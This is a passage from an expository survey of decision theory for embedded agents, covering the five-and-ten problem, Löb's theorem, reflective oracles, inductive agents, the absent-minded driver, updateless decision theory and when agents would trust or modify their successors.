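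Someone choosing which program to write would have no difficulty with the adversarial offer. A program that outputs a₀ gets 1/2 and one that outputs a₁ gets 0, so no deterministic program gets 1. The contradiction arises because the agent that will choose a₀ imagines taking a₁ while its program still outputs a₀, and so values a₁ at 1. If it instead imagined the program's output changing with its choice, it would value a₁ at 0 and could consistently take a₀. The impossibility result therefore depends on what the agent thinks would happen if it chose otherwise.

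### The five-and-ten problem

Knowing one's own choice can cause trouble even when nobody predicts it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, discusses an agent that cares only about money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent knows its own program and a short program describing the world, in which it gets whichever bill it takes.

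The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof of one in which *x* is greater than *y*, and otherwise it takes the 10. If it searches for long enough, it takes the 5, although one would expect it to take the 10.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal proof system strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", then it can prove P. The system therefore cannot prove that its proofs of a statement would be correct unless it can also prove the statement itself.

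Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent searches long enough to find it, and since 5 is more than 0, it takes the 5.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the 10. In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. Every statement that begins "if the agent takes the 10" is therefore true, including the second half of P.
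4. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true.
5. This reasoning uses only the two programs, which the formal system can describe, so the system can carry out the reasoning itself. It can therefore prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true".
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof, although it contains no mistake. "If the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" is true because the agent doesn't take the 10, and "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 10" is also true. The two statements are consistent, but only the second describes what would happen if the agent took the 10. Thinking for longer doesn't help the agent, and because it never takes the 10, it never finds out that its belief was misleading.

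The problem comes partly from the agent's design, because finding a suitable proof can only make it take the 5. Suppose it instead searched proofs from shortest to longest until it found one that gives a payoff for each bill, then took the bill with the higher payoff. In this simple world it would take the 10, because the ordinary proof is very short. But an ordinary proof has to work through how the world behaves, which a spurious proof can skip, so in a complicated enough world the agent would find a spurious proof first.

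A similar problem arises if the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. The probability of getting 10 dollars given that the agent takes the 10 is the probability of both, divided by the probability that it takes the 10. If the agent is certain to take the 5, this is 0/0, which is undefined.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) say the missing piece is an account of what the world would be like if a deterministic part of it did something it doesn't do. The need for this account is easy to miss in a decision tree, because whoever draws the tree has already separated the agent from the world and written down where each option leads. An agent whose description of the world includes itself has to make that separation on its own.

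People rarely notice the difficulty. Someone who knows she will take the 10 may think "I'd have to be blind to take the 5". Unlike the formal agent's odd belief, which is about the better option, hers is about the worse one and so does no harm.

### Keeping the choice uncertain

One remedy is to prevent the agent from establishing what it will do before it has compared its options. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff, it checks each option for a proof that taking the option yields that payoff, and it takes the first option that has such a proof.

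In the five-and-ten problem, this agent first looks for a proof that an action yields 10. If there were a proof that taking the 5 yields 10, the agent would take the 5 and get 5, so the proof's conclusion would be false. Assuming the system proves only truths, no such proof exists. There is a proof that taking the 10 yields 10, so the agent takes the 10.

The same argument rules out spurious proofs about any option the agent checks and passes over. If the agent could prove that it won't take such an option, it could also prove that taking the option yields the payoff it is looking for, because anything follows from a false assumption. It would then take the option, making the first proof's conclusion false.

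This agent can also handle the adversarial offer. If there were a proof that either option yields 1, the agent would take that option and get 1/2 or 0, so there is no such proof. It then looks for an option that yields 1/2, finds a₀, and takes it.

However, the agent has to know when no proof exists, which no ordinary program can determine in general. It also needs a proof that an option leads to a particular payoff, which it may not have if chance is involved. The protection also works only when the agent reasons about itself. Suppose the agent uses its method to evaluate another program's options High, Medium and Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1, and that program always outputs Low. The statement "If the program outputs Medium, it gets 3" is then provable because the program never outputs Medium, so the method may pick Medium as the best option.

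A more obvious way to create uncertainty is to have the agent allow for hardware failure. It then gives every option a nonzero probability, so its conditional probabilities are well defined, but they may still be misleading. Suppose the agent is almost sure it will take the 5, and would take the 10 only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. If such damage leads to other losses worth 20, the expected payoff given that it takes the 10 is 10 − 20 = −10. The agent therefore takes the 5, which confirms what it expected. Its reasoning is wrong because taking the 10 would be a sign of damage but wouldn't cause it.

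Causal decision theory avoids this error by changing the action in the agent's model of the world while leaving the action's causes unchanged. The agent can then consider taking the 10 with undamaged circuits. Soares and Fallenstein object that this requires a model in which the action is a single item, whereas an accurate model would represent the agent as transistors. Some actions may also need more computation than others and make the hardware overheat, and a model without the transistors would leave this out. In the adversarial offer, this method changes the agent's action without changing the other run of its program, so the contradiction returns.

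### Forcing the agent to explore

An agent that faces similar choices repeatedly could occasionally take an option at random. If it wrongly believes that taking the 10 yields nothing, it will eventually take the 10, receive 10 dollars and correct its belief. Without exploration, even Garrabrant and colleagues' logical inductor could keep a misleading estimate, because it gets no feedback about an option that the agent never takes.

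*Embedded Agency* adds that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. One suitable rule is that the agent does something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will choose.

The drawback of random exploration is that an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken as a rule. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can tell what kind of person she is. The interviewer may be unable to foresee a theft that results from random exploration, and may see no point in punishing a single lapse, so such thefts might turn out well for her. But if she concludes from them that she should steal as a rule, the interviewer will see this and not hire her.

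The adversarial offer has the same difficulty if the payoff of a₁ depends on a separate run of the program with its own random numbers. Suppose the agent takes a₀ except on a random 1 per cent of occasions. When it tries a₁, the separate run still has a 0.99 probability of choosing a₀, so the average payoff of a₁ is 0.99. The agent learns that a₁ is better and starts taking it 99 per cent of the time. The average payoff of a₁ then falls to 0.01, so the agent goes back to a₀.

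### Reflective oracles

At some probability between those extremes, the agent would have no reason to switch. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't answer itself. Fallenstein and colleagues define a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle.

The questions take the form "is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, and may answer at random if it is exactly p. The oracle answers separate questions independently, even if they are worded identically.

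A program could ask an oracle whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always answer yes, but then q would be 1. If q is above 1/2, the oracle should always answer no, but then q would be 0. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time and the oracle may answer at random.

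Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all such programs at once. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* explains that the random answers prevent a program from determining a probability exactly. The program can narrow the range to any desired precision, but it can't reliably tell whether the probability is exactly 1/2 and then act to make the answer false.

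An agent can use the oracle to check which of its options has the higher expected utility. In the adversarial offer, let p be the probability that a run of its program chooses a₀, and suppose that the run that determines the payoff of a₁ randomises independently of the run that makes the choice. The expected utility of a₁ is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and that of a₀ is 1/2. If p were above 1/2, a₁ would be better, so the agent should never choose a₀, which would make p 0. If p were below 1/2, a₀ would be better, so the agent should always choose it, which would make p 1. The only consistent value is therefore p = 1/2, where the options tie and the agent may choose between them at random, taking each half the time.

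At the fixed point the ranking is consistent, but the agent gets only 1/2 on average, the same as if it always took a₀. If it takes a₀ with probability p, its average payoff is p/2 + (1 − p)p, which reaches its maximum of 0.5625 at p = 3/4. But a₁ is then worth 3/4 and a₀ only 1/2, so an agent that compares the options one at a time will not keep taking a₀ that often.

The two runs must randomise independently. If both use the same random numbers, they always make the same choice, so a₁ yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, and choosing each option half the time yields only 1/4. Oesterheld and colleagues think that artificial agents can almost always randomise independently in practice, because predicting them would require knowing the machine's state and all its inputs as well as the code. They still find it unsatisfactory for a theory of rational choice to depend on this ability.

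If several agents consult the same reflective oracle, they play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads half the time. In a game with several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play, and it may be worse for all of them than another. By giving the agents a shared oracle, the theory assumes coordination that players in a real game would somehow have to achieve.

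Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent already has a program that gives the consequences of each option, including options it won't take, so the oracle doesn't explain what would happen if the agent chose otherwise. The oracle's only role is to make the comparison possible when those consequences depend on other agents, or other copies of the same agent, that are making their own comparisons.

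A learning agent that expects the world to follow some computable rule usually can't count a copy of itself among the possibilities, because no computable program can predict everything computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* addresses this problem by using reflective oracles to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses of agents that are uncertain which strategies in the class they face. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that a related oracle exists for agents whose possible universes contain agents using the same predictor.

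No program can compute the oracle's answers exactly, but some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*: a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answer, though there may be no way to tell how close a given guess is. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a strong point in favour of the approach, but says the main limitation is that the approach still describes an agent with unlimited computing power.

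### Boundedly rational inductive agents

Oesterheld and colleagues drop the assumption of unlimited computing power and stop assigning values to options the agent doesn't take. Their agent faces a series of decision problems. In each round it chooses an option, states an *estimate* of the reward it will get, and receives a reward between 0 and 1.

The agent compares itself with a set of *hypotheses*, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. If the promised reward is higher than the agent's own estimate, the agent *rejects* the hypothesis in that round. The agent *tests* a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's *record* is the total reward received minus the total reward promised over all the rounds in which the agent tests it.

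A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** The average of the agent's estimates must not exceed the average of its rewards in the long run. More precisely, for any margin above zero, the average excess must eventually stay below that margin.
- **Coverage.** For each hypothesis, either the agent rejects it only finitely many times, or its record falls without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

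Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, or avoid rejecting any hypothesis by always estimating 1, the most a hypothesis can promise. Together, the conditions require the agent to estimate at least as much as any reliable hypothesis promises and to earn what it estimates.

Suppose that in every round the agent can either take a stated amount x, which varies from round to round, or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the digits are evenly split and the agent can't predict them better than chance. One hypothesis always recommends taking the stated amount and promises x. Taking it always yields exactly x, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, therefore, the agent's estimate is always at least x.

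Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The digit pays 0.5 on average, so the hypothesis's record gains about 0.01 per test, and the agent can't reject it forever either. The same is true of a hypothesis that promises 0.499 or any other amount below 0.5. In the long run, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least x and can fall short of 0.5 only by an arbitrarily small amount. To earn that much on average, the agent has to bet on the digit when x is below 0.5 and take x when x is above 0.5, except in a vanishing share of rounds. A hypothesis that promises 0.7 from the digit loses about 0.2 per test, so the agent may keep rejecting it.

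The same reasoning applies to the adversarial offer. If the agent faces it in every round, the hypothesis "take a₀ and expect 1/2" is always correct, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 1/2. Since the agent gets 0 whenever it takes a₁, it can average 1/2 only by taking a₀ in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Whenever the agent tests the hypothesis "take a₁ and expect 1", it gets 1 less than predicted. The agent never has to work out what reward a₁ would have given in a round when it took a₀, which is the question that caused the contradiction.

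In a repeated five-and-ten problem, where taking the 10 gives a reward of 1 and taking the 5 gives 0.5, the agent learns to take the 10. Whenever it tests the hypothesis "take the 10 and expect 1", it gets the reward of 1. The agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis without testing it, so a spurious belief about the 10 can't last forever.

### Testing promises by auction

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Every hypothesis has an account and receives a small allowance each round. It bids the reward it promises or its account balance, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

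The allowances shrink over time, but each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit. For example, the allowance of hypothesis number *i* in round *n* can be 1/(*n* × *i*²). A hypothesis whose promised rewards arrive never runs out of money, while one whose promised rewards don't arrive has to save up before it can win again. In a simple case with two hypotheses, number 1 is "take a₀ and expect 1/2" and number 2 is "take a₁ and expect 1". Number 2 first saves more than 1/2 in time for round 5. It wins, gets no reward and loses its savings. Its next wins are in rounds 34 and 249, so the agent keeps testing a₁, but less and less often.

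The promises make tests on different occasions comparable. Suppose an agent is offered several numbers in each round and receives the one it picks. One rule always picks the highest number. Another picks the lowest number above 1/2 if there is one, and otherwise the highest. If the agent tries the first rule on 0.2 and 0.4 and the second on 0.6 and 0.9, it gets 0.4 from the first and 0.6 from the second, so the worse rule looks better. If the first rule promises the highest number on offer each time, its record shows that it keeps its promises.

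The agent needs slightly more computing power than its hypotheses. If a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice in time, it could always recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1 whenever the agent's estimate was below 1, so the agent would keep rejecting it without ever testing it. The theory therefore doesn't let an agent calculate its own choice in advance and use the result as a hypothesis about what to do.

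A critic could object that the agent ignores how much better it might have done. On the reading that led to the contradiction, it forgoes 1/2 every time it takes a₀, since a₁ would have paid 1. Many theories of learning require this regret to shrink to zero on average. Oesterheld and colleagues reply with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent chooses a₁ with probability p. Option a₁ pays 1/4 + p/2, and a₂ always pays p/4 more than a₁. Always choosing a₁ yields 3/4 with a regret of 1/4, while always choosing a₂ yields only 1/4 with no regret. Minimising regret would minimise the reward. Defenders of causal decision theory would accept that result, as they do in the original problem. The inductive agent learns to take one box in the original problem, so the theory of inductive agents is still subject to that dispute.

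The theory's guarantees also hold only in the limit. An agent could take a₁ in each of its first million rounds and still satisfy both conditions, so the theory doesn't determine what an agent should do when it faces a single adversarial offer. It also doesn't determine how two such agents will behave towards each other. They can learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they can also settle near almost any other pattern that gives each more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed choice.

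The theory counts only the current round's reward. Suppose the agent chooses between 0.6 and 0.5 in odd-numbered rounds. If it takes 0.6, the next round offers only 0.1, and if it takes 0.5, the next round offers only 0.9. The hypothesis that recommends 0.6 and promises a reward of 0.6 is always accurate, so the agent learns to take 0.6. It then averages 0.35 per round, whereas always taking 0.5 would average 0.7. In "take 6 or wait", the agent would likewise learn to take the 6 if the waiting round gave no reward, even if it always chose B afterwards.

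## Ranking whole policies in advance

The learner that cycled between rock, paper and scissors could have stopped cycling by estimating the value of each whole policy. An agent can also compare whole policies without learning. Before anything happens, it ranks every policy by expected utility, then follows the best one throughout.

In "take 6 or wait", the agent can rank policies such as "wait, then choose B" without predicting its later choice, because each policy already specifies that choice. This seems to remove the self-reference, provided that the agent will carry out the policy it ranks first, as a resolute agent would.

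### Where this agrees with backward induction

The job-seeker found the same best plan whether she worked backwards or compared complete plans. The two methods agree for any expected-utility agent that conditionalises, as long as nothing in the world reacts to its policy. The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σₑ P(e) × U(π(e), e)

Here e ranges over the things the agent might observe, π(e) is what the policy prescribes after e, and U(a, e) is the expected utility of option a given e. The job-seeker's planned response to a good interview, for example, appears only in the term for a good interview, so the agent can choose the best response to each observation separately. The agent compares P(e) × U(a, e) across the options in advance, and U(a, e) after observing e. Since P(e) is the same positive number for every option, both comparisons rank the options in the same order.

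Statisticians have long argued about which comparison is right. In Abraham Wald's theory, a statistician chooses a whole procedure for turning data into decisions before seeing any data. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) describes this as appropriate when the statistician must commit in advance and controversial otherwise. Bayesians object to judging a procedure by what it would have done with data that were never observed. The job-seeker makes the same choices either way, so the dispute doesn't affect her case.

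The choice between ranking whole policies in advance and reasoning backwards starts to matter when the agent's policy affects which situations it faces. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a blackmailer who can perfectly predict a wealthy artificial agent. He has a computer virus that will cost the agent 150 million dollars unless it pays him 100 million, and he will release the virus only if he is sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so an agent that reasons backwards pays, and the blackmailer, foreseeing this, releases it. An agent with a policy of refusing never faces the threat and loses nothing. The two methods disagree because P(e), the probability of facing the threat, depends on what the policy prescribes if the threat comes.

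Refusing does carry a risk, because the blackmailer might wrongly release the virus against refusers. If this happens with probability ε, the refusing agent loses 150ε million on average, which is less than 100 million as long as ε is below 2/3. But an agent that faces the virus because of such a mistake then has to lose an extra 50 million to follow a policy that has already failed as a deterrent.

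### The absent-minded driver

The two methods can also disagree when nobody is predicting anything. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a driver planning, before he leaves a bar, how to get home. The highway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (worth 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

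Suppose first that he can't randomise. Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he knows his plan takes him past both, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either. Leaving now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he gets by continuing. But if he would leave for this reason now, he would also have left at the first exit, so he must still be at the first exit and ought to continue. His view of the plan changes at the exit even though his tastes haven't changed and he always knew he would reach one.

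Randomising helps him. If he continues with probability p at each exit, the plan is worth

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an agent can gain from randomising in this way only if it may face the same situation twice without knowing it.

At an exit, let α be his probability that it is the first one. If he now resolves to continue with probability p from here on, he expects

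α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

The best p is (7α − 3)/(6α), or 0 if that is negative, and it equals 2/3 only if he is certain that he is at the first exit. He has no reason to be certain, because over many trips with the planned policy he reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first. So α should be 3/5, and the formula then gives a probability of 1/3 for continuing. Evaluated from the bar, that policy has an expected payoff of only 1.

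He even values the original plan differently once he is on the road. If α is 3/5, continuing with probability 2/3 is worth 0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.6. So at an exit he would turn down an offer of 4/3 to abandon the trip, though he considered that offer fair in the bar.

The only policy that survives this kind of review is to continue with probability 4/9. Following it makes α equal to 9/13, and the formula then gives 4/9 again. This policy has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when judged from the bar, so by reviewing his plan the driver ends up with a worse policy than the one he started with.

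### What the driver controls at an exit

The calculation at the exit combines two assumptions that don't fit together well. One is that if the driver is at the first exit, he can also change what he will do at the second. The other is that α stays at 3/5, the value his old policy produced, even though his new policy affects where he is likely to be.

One could let α change with the policy. A commenter on Wei Dai's 2009 post *The Absent-Minded Driver* sets α to 1/(1 + p), so that the driver expects (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). This is highest when p is about 0.53, which again differs from 2/3. The commenter attributes the difference to counting some trips twice. On a trip that reaches the second exit, the driver does the calculation twice but receives only one payoff. The formula would be right for a driver who made a separate bet on his payoff at every exit. Counting each trip once, at the first exit,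 which every trip reaches, gives 4p − 3p² and the policy of 2/3 again.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in an article also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ but that there is no inconsistency. In their view, the driver at an exit controls only what he does there, though he knows that he reasons the same way at both exits.

Suppose the driver treats his probability of continuing at the other exit as fixed at 2/3. Leaving now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues, his expected payoff is (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, so continuing is also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The options tie, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) identifies the same assumption with causal decision theory, since what the driver does at one exit doesn't cause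 what he does at the other.

Piccione and Rubinstein had considered this solution themselves, and proved that a policy that is best in advance always passes the test. A policy can also pass because each choice is best given the other, even though changing both would be better, so the driver can't rely on the test to find the best policy. But if he can't randomise, no policy passes. When he expects to continue at the other exit, leaving is worth 2 and continuing 1. When he expects to leave there, he must be at the first exit, where continuing is worth 4 and leaving 0.

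In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein also deny that the driver has to see his position this way. They ask why he should assume that changing his mind has no bearing on what he will do when identical circumstances come up again. They object similarly to Itzhak Gilboa's proposal to treat the driver as two agents, with chance deciding which acts first. That game has an extra equilibrium in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, because the agent that continues acts first half the time, but no single driver could achieve it.

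They say they have no firm view about how to resolve the paradox, but they think it obvious that a driver who can commit himself should commit to 2/3. This is a point in favour of ranking policies in advance, because the answer at the exit depends on what the driver thinks he controls and how he counts his trips, while in the bar he can choose without assuming anything about either.

### Updateless decision theory

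Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) builds this idea into a general theory, which became known as *updateless decision theory*, or UDT. An agent following UDT does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything.

Dai's agent is a program, S, that takes an input X containing all its memories and observations and returns an output Y. The world is another program, which runs S. If S returns Y on input X, every other run of S or an equivalent program on that input also returns Y. The agent therefore evaluates the output of a computation that may occur in several places, such as its own hardware and a predictor's model of it.

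The agent may not know which program describes its world, so it has a list of candidates, P₁, P₂ and so on. Its preferences rank combinations ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩, where each Eᵢ is a complete history of how Pᵢ runs. An outcome in this theory covers what happens in every world on the list, including worlds that the agent's observations have ruled out as its own. If the agent cares about each world independently of the others, its utility is a weighted sum over worlds. The weights serve as prior probabilities, but they are part of the agent's preferences and don't change with its observations.

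For each possible output, the agent estimates how likely each combination of histories would be, then returns the output with the highest expected utility. It doesn't update its probabilities on what it observes. It can ignore worlds where S never receives X and nothing else depends on the output, but only because its choice makes no difference there.

An agent that ranks whole policies in advance often acts as if it had conditionalised. In one of Dai's examples, an urn contains five red and five white balls, and the agent states a probability of red before each draw and receives a logarithmic score for accuracy. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, such as 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn.

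In *counterfactual mugging*, a problem due to Vladimir Nesov, ranking policies in advance recommends a different choice from ranking actions after updating. In the version in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails it pays the agent 100 dollars if the agent would have handed over the 10 on heads. The policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45 dollars, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of 0. An agent that conditionalises on seeing heads will refuse, because paying would now only lose it 10 dollars. An updateless agent will pay, because it follows the policy it ranked highest before the toss.

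The absent-minded driver is an easy case for the theory. Both exits give S the same input apart from a random string, and S does best on average by exiting for a third of the possible strings. S never uses the probability that it is at the first exit. One commenter on Dai's post about the driver agrees that this works but finds it unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* singles the case out because only the driver's poor memory links his two choices.

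Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, still requires some self-prediction because it picks the best response to one input at a time. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button, has its memory erased, learns that this is its second turn, and presses again. It gets 10 dollars for green both times, 5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expects to press green on the other turn with probability q, green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is below 1/3. In 2010 Dai proposed ranking whole policies instead, a version now called UDT 1.1. UDT 1.1 compares "green twice" with "red twice" directly, without having to estimate q.

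In both versions, the ranking of outcomes is fixed and does not refer to the agent. The agent enters the calculation when it estimates what would happen if S returned a given output, which it must do even for outputs that S will not return. Dai assigns these estimates to a "mathematical intuition" module, which he calls a placeholder for an unsolved problem. The agent that took 5 dollars instead of 10 got an estimate of this kind wrong.

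### What a fixed starting point costs

The choices of an agent that never updates depend heavily on its starting probabilities. In counterfactual mugging, paying is the better policy only if the starting probability of heads is below 10/11. An agent that starts at 0.95 will always refuse, and one that starts at 0.5 will always pay.

Evidence can still affect what such an agent does, but how much depends on the agent's environment. Demski and colleagues consider a coin of unknown bias, with every bias initially equally likely. The agent watches some practice tosses before the one that counts. Suppose first that, on tails, Omega asks what the agent would have done on heads after seeing those same practice tosses. The best policy is then to estimate the bias and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. An agent that had updated on the practice tosses would want to commit to the same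 rule.

Now suppose that, on tails, Omega pays the 100 dollars with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen. The best policy is then to pay after any run of practice tosses, even one that makes heads almost certain. If a run has probability x, agreeing to pay after it adds 50x dollars to the agent's expected gain from tails and at most 10x dollars to its expected cost from heads. Demski and colleagues generalise from this that UDT acts as if it had updated unless it expects its response in one situation to affect what happens in others.

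A second problem is that the agent has to rank its policies before doing the calculations that would show which is best. Suppose Omega uses a remote binary digit of π instead of a coin. An agent that ranks its policies before working out the digit gives each value a probability of 1/2 and adopts the policy of paying. If it works out the digit first and finds that Omega will ask for money, it adopts the policy of refusing. The theory requires a fixed starting point but doesn't specify how much thinking the agent should do before that point.

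Choosing a policy early is dangerous for an agent that isn't logically omniscient. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so the agent has little reason to be bound by what it would have wanted then. It could instead adopt a policy that responds to its own later calculations as well as to observations, such as "work out the digit, then decide". To rank such policies, it needs probabilities for the complete states of belief it might reach. But a statement describing one of those states is far longer than any the inductor has yet assigned a probability. Demski and colleagues outline an unpublished proposal by Sam Eisenstat for extending the probabilities to such statements, and conjecture that with further conditions it would support a version of UDT 1.0.

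### Whether a decision rule recommends itself

An agent that can't settle everything in advance can still ask whether it wants its later self to use its present decision rule. Piccione and Rubinstein put a question of this kind to the driver. At each exit, a program works out the rational policy, then offers him a choice between carrying it out and replacing it with a program that continues with some other probability from then on. If the rational policy is to continue with probability 2/3, and he maximises expected utility with α at 3/5, he will accept a replacement that continues with probability 1/3, because he values it at 1.8 and the original at 1.6.

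In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) turns the question into a test for decision theories. An agent chooses which theory to use for a decision before knowing what that decision will be. A theory is *self-recommending* if it permits choosing itself, and *self-undermining* if it doesn't. Pettigrew argues that a self-undermining theory can't be correct, since it could never be irrational for an ideal agent to use the correct account of rationality. Passing the test is little evidence that a theory is correct, because a theory that permits every option also permits itself.

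According to *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025), expected utility theory always passes this test in Savage's form, where the agent's choice has no bearing on the state of the world. The expected utility of a way of choosing is an average over the decisions the agent may face, so choosing the best option in each gives the highest average. Policies agreed with backward induction for the same reason.

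They find that theories that allow for attitudes to risk undermine themselves under some kinds of uncertainty about which decision the agent will face. Suppose the cautious agent who turned down a gamble after an unfavourable test, and who weights an improvement of probability p by p², is equally likely to face either of two decisions tomorrow. One is between 10 and 0, and she will take the 10. The other is between a certain 4 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. She values the gamble at 0.6² × 10 = 3.6, so she will take the 4.

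Today, she does not yet know which decision she will face. If she follows her own theory tomorrow, she has an equal chance of getting 10 or 4, which she values today at 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 5.5. If she instead maximised expected utility tomorrow, she would take the gamble, and her overall chance of getting 10 would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. She values that today at 0.64 × 10 = 6.4. Since 6.4 is more than 5.5, her own theory implies that she should use a different theory tomorrow.

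Her defender can say that her theory is about how to respond to the risks she faces when she chooses, and that those risks are different before she knows which decision is coming. On that view, the theory's advice is correct on both days, and it conflicts because her situation changes. Pettigrew's argument assumes that correct advice can't conflict in this way, but defenders of risk-sensitivity have already had to reject that assumption to justify paying to avoid free evidence.

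The result for imprecise probabilities is more mixed. Pettigrew's 2023 draft concluded that nearly all the decision theories for them are self-undermining. The 2025 article finds that the popular ones never straightforwardly undermine themselves, but often require the agent to coordinate its choices across decisions it might face, as an expected-utility maximiser would.

Suppose the woman whose probability for a company's profit ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 now follows a theory that permits any option that is best by some probability in that range. Tomorrow she will choose between a certain 4 and a bet that pays 10 if she wins. The bet is equally likely to be on a profit or against one, and her theory permits her to take or refuse either. Always refusing is worth 4, while always betting is worth 5 whatever the probability x of a profit, since 0.5 × 10x + 0.5 × 10(1 − x) = 5. Her theory therefore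 forbids the strategy of always refusing, though it permits each refusal separately. It also forbids tossing a coin each time, which is worth 4.5. Once she is offered the bet, the theory does not require her to keep to a strategy it permitted the day before.

### When an agent would leave its successors alone

Savage's assumption excludes worlds that react to how the agent chooses. In those worlds, even an expected-utility maximiser may want to change its decision rule. For example, a causal decision theorist who knows she will face Newcomb's problem, and can alter herself before the prediction, would make herself someone who takes only the opaque box, because that change would cause the predictor to put a million dollars in it.

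*Understanding Trust* is about when an agent would not want to make such changes. One agent trusts another, which may be its own later self, if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other given the chance. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them over time. Some of the agent's actions are self-modifications that force it to respond in a certain way to a later observation. Each self-modification has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits.

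In the simplest theorem, an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. The theorem assumes *policy fairness*, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it leads to, not on whether self-modification produced that behaviour. For every policy that includes self-modifications, there is another that behaves identically without them, so the two have the same expected utility.

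Demski and colleagues consider this result unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 makes all its choices in one calculation, so it has no later decision to trust. They want a theorem for agents that can't predict exactly what their successors will do. UDT 1.0 is a better candidate because it treats each choice separately, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, an agent about to press red because it expects red on the other turn would force itself to press green both times if it could.

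Their first theorem for UDT 1.0 rules this out by assumption. Besides fairness, it assumes that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then each of that policy's actions, judged separately, is at least as good as the action the agent actually takes. The two-button example violates this, because "green twice" is better overall while a single green press looks worse. Demski and colleagues admit that the theorem relies too heavily on this assumption, since the agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that its choices are good.

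Their main theorem has the agent reason about its own rule. It makes five assumptions:

- A self-modification changes the response to just one other observation, and can't force further self-modifications.
- A self-modification is worth exactly as much as its harmless double would be if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway.
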